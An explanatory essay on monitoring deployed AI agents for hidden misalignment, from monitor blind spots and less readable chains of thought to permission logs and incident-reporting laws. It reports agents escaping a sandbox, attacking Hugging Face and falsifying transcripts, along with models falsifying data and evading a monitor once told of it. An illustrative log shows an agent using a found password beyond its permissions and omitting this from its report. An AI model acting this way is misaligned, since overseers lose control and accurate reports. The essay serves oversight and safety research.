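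Extra monitors help less if they miss the same sessions. Suppose each of three monitors misses 20% of bad sessions. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. But if every model in that family misses the same 10% of bad sessions, the three together will miss at least 10%, and adding a fourth from the family won't lower that minimum. Older models probably differ from the agent in some ways, but they may be less able to follow its work and may have learned from much of the same data.

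Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports on a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When AISI also gave the monitor the full chain of thought, it failed to flag 51%. AISI warned that models from the same family may fail in the same cases.

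This result is worrying, but it doesn't establish that shared faults caused it. A shared blind spot would explain why the monitor missed a violation in the actions, but not why it missed more after reading the reasoning. The agent's justification may have persuaded the monitor, and might have persuaded an unrelated model too. Testing another developer's model on the same records would help to separate these explanations. However, OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference.

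However, in the evaluations OpenAI uses to track how easy its models are to monitor, monitors that can read a model's reasoning do substantially better than those that see only its actions. Reasoning probably helps when it contains evidence that the actions lack, and hurts when it contains an innocent explanation for something the monitor should have investigated.

### Reasoning that reveals less

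Much of the confidence in monitoring rests on the chain of thought, because it can reveal intentions that a model's actions don't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), endorsed by researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, called monitoring it promising but warned that this might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. A model that can't shape its reasoning on request would presumably struggle to hide a plan in it.

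Six months later, Astra had largely lost that limitation. OpenAI measures how well a model controls its reasoning by giving it a problem and an instruction about that reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. AISI also found an increase in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

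Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Sol has a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that takes a human 3.6 minutes. For Astra, the estimate was 30.9 minutes, though AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Even when nobody asked it to hide anything, Astra tended to write shorter reasoning that left out evidence the monitor needed. Most of this gap closed when Astra wrote longer reasoning.

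This decline makes a fall in alerts harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and judged misalignment from the chain of thought. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra may behave better, but the count would also have fallen by about this much if the two models behaved the same and the monitor's recall was about half as high for Astra as for Sol.

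Tests that check actions instead of reasoning suggest that much of the improvement is real. In a very hard hacking exercise with a tempting target outside the assignment, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In simulated workplaces, the share of runs with a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized payment, fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. OpenAI relies on results like these to argue that better alignment justified releasing a model that is harder to monitor.

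OpenAI also replies that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, and that it has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a difficult task inside innocent-looking text. In one test, the researchers gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only by reasoning at length, and told it to work on them secretly. A monitor with access to the full record always caught it. A complicated plot would therefore be more likely to leave evidence than a simple act that needs no written reasoning, such as giving a worse answer.

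OpenAI's policy of not grading the chain of thought in training offers some further protection, but OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally read the reasoning in some training runs for released models. It found no clear damage but could not rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

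But the policy addresses only one cause of less informative reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of this kind affected Astra, yet Astra's reasoning still became less informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) traces the trend to several ordinary parts of building a model. Better initial training and some design changes help models solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over that reasoning. The paper concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

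The study's two measures only approximate how well a monitor would do. Inc. Russia notes that in some of its tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so the trend is clearer than its effect on monitoring. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card doesn't give the limit.

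Competition between AI companies may also make models harder to monitor. Some safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI had built Astra as a "looped Transformer", which runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more work between written words. According to Fortune (2026), they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. If such designs spread, each new model will make a lack of alerts from chain-of-thought monitors weaker evidence against hidden misalignment.

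### Models that recognize observation

A model that can tell when it is being watched could behave well only then. Models now often say during tests that they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days before its release, found that at the highest reasoning setting the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of the standard runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence in either direction, because the model showed so much awareness of testing and Apollo had so little time.

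Records of real use are more informative than test results because models less often suspect a test during real use. Exame reports that in an OpenAI study of six models, this suspicion appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of sessions from real use of Codex. OpenAI also checked whether such suspicion explained Astra's better record in the replayed coding tasks. When it excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. The check misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down, which is a growing problem if its written reasoning is becoming less complete.

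In real use, a model may know it is being monitored without thinking that it is in a test. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target and, in some runs, mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. This monitor caught every attack without the warning but well below 100% of attacks with it, even though OpenAI had not asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also read the actions still caught every attack. In a separate test on sandbagging, a similar warning made no clear difference, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

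The best reply to this threat is that models are bad at judging when they are being watched. They suspect tests in real sessions, and in Anthropic's security incidents Claude mistook real systems for a simulation. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is unmonitored would therefore miss many real opportunities and sometimes misbehave in front of a monitor. These mistakes raise the developer's effective recall, as in the example of the model that guesses wrong 2% of the time.

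Universal monitoring might also deter a misaligned model from misbehaving. Customers would then benefit as much as they would from an aligned model, while the monitoring continued. A lack of alerts would be evidence that the model and monitor are safe together, but it would not justify using the model where the monitor does not run, such as on a customer connection that the system doesn't cover.

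### The case for optimism

Most of the misbehavior that developers have found so far was done openly and was related to the task. OpenAI attributes misbehavior in coding mainly to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It has never found a genuine case in its most severe category, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote plainly about what they were doing, although they had every opportunity to be more discreet.

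This affects our estimate of q, the chance that a misaligned model would trigger no alerts. It would be odd for a model that is careless about hundreds of small violations to conceal a large one flawlessly. If current models had hidden motives, we would expect some failed or half-hearted attempts to act on them among the tens of millions of sessions that OpenAI has reviewed. On this view, q is closer to 10% than to 90%, and a lack of alerts is considerable evidence against hidden misalignment.

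One objection is that developers train their models not to repeat detected misconduct, so over time the faults that remain will increasingly be those that monitors miss. Another is that the warning period could be short. Control over the chain of thought rose from 1.7% to 60.9% across three models, and a similar jump in the ability to conceal misconduct might leave few clumsy attempts to detect beforehand. These objections are reasons to estimate q again for each new model, though they aren't evidence that a current model is hiding anything.

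A lack of alerts is most reassuring about faults that a model does not try to hide. Deployment covers far more sessions than testing does, and real users bring requests, files and combinations of tools that no test designer would have thought of. A test of 10,000 cases with perfect recall and no failures would put an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300 on the rate of a fault. Ten million sessions without an alert would lower that bound to about 1 in 330,000, even if the monitor caught only a tenth of the cases.

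## What would monitoring of deployed agents need to add?

Developers could detect more of a model's own misbehavior in customers' work if they kept better records of each session, tested their monitors on live traffic, and let outsiders check the results. The table lists seven additions. OpenAI and Anthropic already do parts of most of them, but mainly for agents used by their own staff.

| Addition | What it would reveal | Who could supply it | Current practice |
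|---|---|---|---|
| A record of the task and permissions | Actions beyond what the customer allowed | Customer and application builder | OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads the instructions in a session but may lack permissions kept elsewhere |
| Independent records from the systems the agent acts on | False transcripts and unreported effects | Customer, cloud provider and outside services | OpenAI checks them for sensitive internal work |
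| Comparison across customers by model version | A fault that each customer sees only once | Model developer | OpenAI compares versions on chats and on its employees' coding tasks |
| Random review of unflagged sessions | Misconduct that the monitor misses | Whoever holds the records | OpenAI rechecks a sample automatically, and Anthropic's researchers read some internal trajectories |
| Planted test cases | The monitor's recall, and whether people respond well | Model developer or an outside tester | OpenAI stages misconduct in its own tests |
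| Power to pause an agent or withdraw a model | Nothing new, but it limits the harm | Customer, application builder and model developer | OpenAI can pause covered agents in some products |
| Outside access to the results | Errors and omissions in the developer's account | Model developer, or a regulator that requires it | Voluntary and narrow, as in METR's six days at OpenAI |

### What the agent had permission to do

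The most useful addition is a record of what the customer asked for and permitted, made before the agent starts work. Without it, a monitor often can't distinguish an unauthorized action from a routine one. Snowflake, a cloud data company, had this problem when it tested a detector of dangerous activity on internal agent sessions. Its reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, together with the original requests and any evidence of authorization. They confirmed 21 detections and found that 561 sessions were authorized engineering or security work. Another 26 needed more context, and two were possible detections.

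The detector's precision was therefore about 3.4%, or 8% if all the unresolved cases were real. Much of the authorized work looked risky because it involved the same steps as an attack, such as checking permissions or looking for security weaknesses. Snowflake concluded that neither the agent's method nor the detector's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context.

These figures come from the vendor's own data and its reviewers' judgments, and Snowflake doesn't present them as the accuracy to expect in real use. They cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show what the detector missed. Snowflake designed the detector to find people misusing agents for cyberattacks, not misalignment in general. Some of the confirmed cases were agents that had gone beyond the apparent scope of a request, but Snowflake doesn't say how many.

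### A sample log entry

The following invented entry describes the earlier session in which a shop owner asked an agent to get his tests to pass. It includes the kinds of evidence Snowflake now wants reviewers to have first: who owns the systems, what was authorized, how far the request extended, and what effect the action had.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session | No. 4471, March 3, 09:02 to 10:15 |
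| Model and application | Exact version of the model and of the coding assistant built on it |
| Request | Get the failing test suite to pass |
| Permissions | Read and change the shop's code and the practice database; use nothing else |
| Source of permissions | The shop's owner, at 09:02; no later changes |
| Action under review | At 09:41, logged in to the live order database and copied one table |
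| Credential | A colleague's password, which the agent found in the code |
| Independent record | The live database's own log shows the login and the copying |
| Effect | Real order data is now in the practice database; nothing deleted |
| Agent's final report | All tests pass; no mention of the login |
| Reviewer's decision | Overreach and an incomplete report |
| Reason | The permissions exclude the live database |

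The permissions field lets the reviewer tell overreach from authorized work, because the action, the credential and the effect would have been the same if the owner had allowed the login. The effect shows how urgent the case is. The credential shows how the agent got in, but a working password doesn't prove permission, since the database would have accepted it from anyone.

The source and timing of the permissions matter too. An outsider's note planted in the code would not count, and neither would approval the owner gave at 10:20, after seeing that the tests had passed. That approval might mean he doesn't mind, but the agent didn't have it at 09:41.

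Few customers will write out detailed permissions for every task. The company that built the coding assistant could fill in most of the field from the customer's access settings and apply cautious defaults to the rest, such as barring an agent from using passwords it happens to find. The assistant could ask for an exception when it needs one, which would also create a record of the answer.

### Records from outside the session

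A log entry based only on the transcript may be wrong, because agents can falsify transcripts, as they did with parts of some transcripts before the Hugging Face attack. The live database's own login record is harder to falsify, as long as the agent has no administrator rights there. If the shop's transcript had left out the login, this record might have been the only evidence of it. It could also show what happened after the session, such as a scheduled job the agent left running.

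The customer usually holds these records, though the cloud provider or an outside service may hold some. To use them, a reviewer has to match events across systems, which is much easier if every system stores the same session number and keeps accurate time. Someone also has to save the records before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, warns that by the time a developer learns of an incident, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten.

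### Testing the monitor on live traffic

A developer that counts confirmed cases by model version to find faults common to all customers must allow for differences in how customers use each version. Suppose version A misbehaves in 10 of every million short tasks and 100 of every million long ones, while version B misbehaves in 8 and 80, a rate 20% lower for both. If 90% of A's tasks are short but only half of B's are, the overall rates are 19 per million for A and 44 for B, so B looks more than twice as bad. The log therefore needs to record the length and type of each task as well as the model version.

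Random review of unflagged sessions can reveal misconduct that the monitor misses, especially if reviewers read a larger share of the sessions in which an agent could do serious damage. Suppose a monitor leaves 1,000,000 sessions unflagged, and in 10,000 of these the agent had administrator access. Reviewers read 1,000 sessions from the administrator group and 1,000 from the rest. If they find three bad sessions in the administrator group, the best estimate for the whole group is 30. If they find none in the rest, the developer learns much less, because the rate there could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean almost 3,000 bad sessions.

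Planted cases test recall directly. A developer could set up a fictional customer and stage misconduct there as OpenAI does in its own tests. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 cases, its recall for that kind of misconduct is probably between 83% and 94%. The test should continue until somebody responds, because a correct alert is useless if people dismiss it, as OpenAI's responders did in June 2026. The responders shouldn't know which cases are staged, and the fictional customer needs its own systems so that the test can't harm a real one.

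Both methods can miss misconduct. Reviewers can overlook subtle sabotage even in a session they read carefully, and planted cases cover only misconduct that somebody has thought of. An outside tester who keeps the planted cases secret would at least prevent the developer from tuning its monitor to them.

### Pausing an agent and withdrawing a model

A developer can pause an agent by refusing its next request to the model, since the agent can't choose another step without the model's response. But a command the agent has already started on the customer's machine will keep running. The customer has to stop that command and cancel any passwords or keys the agent holds. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a "kill switch" and kept running until someone stopped it manually.

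A pause can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the customer with two incomplete copies. The application builder can reduce this risk by having the agent save its progress and by defining safe stopping points. A monitor that often raises false alarms should probably pause only the flagged actions that would be hard to undo, and send the rest for review.

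If the fault lies in the model, pausing one agent doesn't protect other customers. The developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but customers who depend on the model will object and the developer will lose revenue, so it is better to decide in advance what evidence would justify withdrawal. The EU code calls for developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. A developer could name a monitoring result as one of these conditions, such as a confirmed rate of unauthorized logins above a certain level.

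California may also acquire this power. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports on recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on November 18. They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and require developers to have verified procedures for doing so. Such an order would have little effect on private copies of an open-weight model, because developers can't shut them down.

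### Letting outsiders check

Developers have a commercial interest in reporting few incidents, so their monitoring results are more credible if outsiders can check them. The EU code partly provides for such checks. Developers that sign it agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model, to its chain of thought if it has one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. These developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days.

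This access to the model is valuable, but it doesn't include records of what the model did for customers. An evaluator could test whether a model tends to use passwords it finds, but couldn't check how often the model had done so at real companies or whether the monitor had detected it. To check those things, the evaluator would need a sample of flagged and unflagged sessions, the reviewers' decisions and the results of planted tests.

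Developers can also limit what outsiders investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. California has begun to build a system of outside checks that depends less on developers' goodwill. According to Random Lengths News, one new law sets up a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI models, and another creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The November recommendations would require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

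### Who is responsible for which part

No single company can supply all of this. Suppose a small software firm built the shop's coding assistant on a large developer's model and runs it on a cloud provider's servers. The model developer can compare customers, retrain the model and withdraw it, but may see only the text that passes through the model. The cloud provider can supply records of logins and network traffic, and on some platforms it also runs the safeguards.

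The software firm chooses the agent's tools and decides when the agent must ask before acting, so the firm is best placed to record permissions and provide a way to pause the agent. The shop's owner decides what the agent may do and can best judge whether it went too far. He also bears much of the harm, although he probably has the least expertise of the four.

This division leaves gaps even if everyone does their part. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses agents to verify new clients' identities and check their credit. A full record would include every call to the model, every tool the agents used and every exchange between agents. The bank couldn't assemble this record even if it were willing to pay for it, because the data is spread among companies that don't share it.

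Legal duties only partly follow this division. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, from Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A bank's credit-checking agent could come under both articles, but the shop's coding assistant would probably come under Article 55 at most. The shop's owner, who is most likely to discover the unauthorized login, would then have no duty to tell anyone.

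To address this gap, the EU code has developers tell users and application builders how to report incidents. Contracts could go further by requiring builders to report confirmed overreach within a few days and, in return, requiring the developer to tell them when other customers have had the same problem.

### Agent identifiers and shared logs

Sometimes the affected party is outside this chain. When Claude published a malicious package on PyPI during a test, the site removed it without learning where it came from. It could have helped if Claude's actions had carried an agent identifier, a label that shows the affected system which agent acted and whom to contact. With such a label, Hugging Face could also have contacted OpenAI on the day it noticed the intrusion.

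The EU code lists "model identifications" as an example of a technique that could make agents safer, along with special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. It doesn't specify what an identifier should contain or require developers to use any of these techniques.

An agent that is already breaking rules may remove its label, so the label should come from something the agent doesn't control, such as the network gateway that its requests pass through. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet without using the official gateway, so their traffic would have had no label. Labels would work better for an agent that oversteps while using its normal connections, as the shop's agent did. A permanent label would also compromise privacy by letting websites track a customer's agents. A new code for each session, which only the issuer could trace, would reveal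 less.

Shared logs would help the companies in the chain combine what they know. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agents' records, covering which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They want the format to specify from the start who can read the records and how long companies keep them. These records would make it much easier to reconstruct what the shop's agent did, but they would not be enough to decide whether the agent was allowed to do it. A shared format should therefore also include permissions, which Snowflake's reviewers needed to clear most of the flagged sessions.

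### What the law counts as an incident

Reporting laws could bring a model's misconduct to the attention of people outside the company, but most misconduct by today's agents falls below their thresholds. In the text of California's SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
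- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore covers models that act on their own, but only when the potential harm is very large.

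The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories. It is final and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois has adopted the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

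Only the fourth category covers a model's behavior before anyone is hurt, and it comes close to describing hidden misalignment. But it applies only when the model deceives its developer. The shop's agent left the login out of its report to a customer, so the omission wouldn't count, however serious.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the conditions are to meet. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had been more tentative in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries. METR later found that agents had falsified transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception but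 adds little to the case for increased catastrophic risk.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, which is that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion in the law's text applies only to the fourth category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply.

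The EU code instead starts from the harm and covers cases where the model was directly or indirectly involved. One category is a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The code doesn't require proof that the model deceived anyone or that a catastrophe has become more likely. Under this wording, the Hugging Face attack would probably count.

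| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious cyberattack by a model, without injuries or vast damage | Only if it meets the deception test | Only if it meets the deception test | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer's monitors, with no harm yet | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Not by itself |
| A model deceives a customer, with little harm | No | No | No |
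| Usual deadline for a first report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |

Both state laws also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code requires more detail than either law. A full report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. But a near miss doesn't require its own report, so a developer with only near misses may have nothing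 to report.

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. This gives developers a reason not to look, since a company with no misalignment monitor will find and report fewer incidents than a company with a good one. The EU code partly corrects this by requiring its signatories to monitor their models after release. Its examples of methods include user feedback, privacy-preserving logs and checks on hidden chains of thought, but developers can choose among them, so a signatory could probably comply without comparing agents' actions with their permissions.

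Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report an event if it is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, revealed an advanced capability in a dangerous field, or showed that a safeguard had failed. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to report in May that its agents had reached the internet without permission. Minor cases could go into periodic summaries, so that developers wouldn't have to file a separate report for every misused password.

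CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) reports that California's governor asked for ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, and the November recommendations would expand incident reporting. In *pacing our model development*, OpenAI calls for SB 53 to require monitoring for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. That would cover the setting where the Hugging Face attack happened, but not customers' use of agents.

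A federal bill that Anthropic supports sets about the same high threshold as SB 53. According to Tom's Hardware, it would give independent evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if a catastrophe of that size seemed likely. The bill might stop a very dangerous release, but it would reveal little about ordinary overreach.

Customers will learn little from these reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to give details, but a bank choosing between two models can't tell from the totals which one exceeds its permissions more often.

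### What better monitoring would cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. If OpenAI monitored 30 of every 100 units of computing, monitoring would add about 6 units. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) likens the increase to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, which is misleading when only part of the computing is monitored. When OpenAI gave the estimate in August, the monitoring covered training and evaluations with tools for its more capable models, and all use of Astra with tools. Extending it to every customer's agents would take much more computing in total, though OpenAI says the percentage varies a good deal between tasks.

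Screening everything with a simple check first can reduce the computing that monitoring requires. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to cut the extra computing for one set of misuse classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Developers could do something similar for misalignment if they had a record of permissions. An ordinary program could compare the name of each database an agent opens with a list of permitted ones. This check would have caught the shop's agent without using a language model, but it would miss an agent that misused a database it was allowed to open.

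The work of human review is harder to reduce. Snowflake's reviewers read about 29 flagged sessions for every confirmed case. If each session took 20 minutes to review, they would have spent nearly 10 hours per confirmed case. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity teams, in which 71% of staff report burnout and analysts routinely miss important alerts among the false ones. Reviewers also need to understand the work the agents do. Someone who checks a bank's agents has to be able to tell whether a refusal of credit was defensible or discriminatory.

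Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match monitoring to the risk of each deployment and keep useful logs instead of recording every step. An agent that summarizes meeting notes would get less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. This is sensible, but companies should assess risk by what the agent can access as well as by its task. The agent that added a meeting to everyone's calendar had a harmless task, but it became dangerous when it found a password. Selective logs could also omit the step that would have shown where the password came from.

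Some misconduct may be easier to prevent than to detect. If the live database had accepted logins only from approved machines, the colleague's password would have been useless to the shop's agent. Snowflake treats its detector as a supplement to such restrictions. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is still necessary because restrictions work only against failures that somebody has predicted.

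Better records also threaten customers' privacy. The sample entry shows which systems the shop uses, where it left a password and what its employees were doing. Snowflake replaces identities with aliases and removes sensitive data before its detector reads a session. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the detector doesn't read the session. The sessions with the most sensitive data may therefore go unchecked, unless a person follows up on each excluded session.

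The shop could keep the full entry and send the developer only the model version, the task type, the finding of overreach and its severity. The developer could still compare versions across customers and ask for more information if a pattern appeared. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already divide information roughly this way but would need a separate category for overreach by the agent.

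The last drawback is that using a monitor may make it unreliable. OpenAI's policy of leaving rewards unchanged after an alert avoids directly teaching a model to hide its misconduct, but choosing between models by their alert counts can have a similar effect. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts, the count can't show whether that version behaves best or is best at escaping notice.

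A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some monitors and planted cases out of both training and the choice of which version to release. If alerts from the main monitor fall while these separate checks find as much misconduct as before, the model has probably become harder to catch rather than better behaved. Once the developer starts using the separate checks to choose models, it will need new checks.
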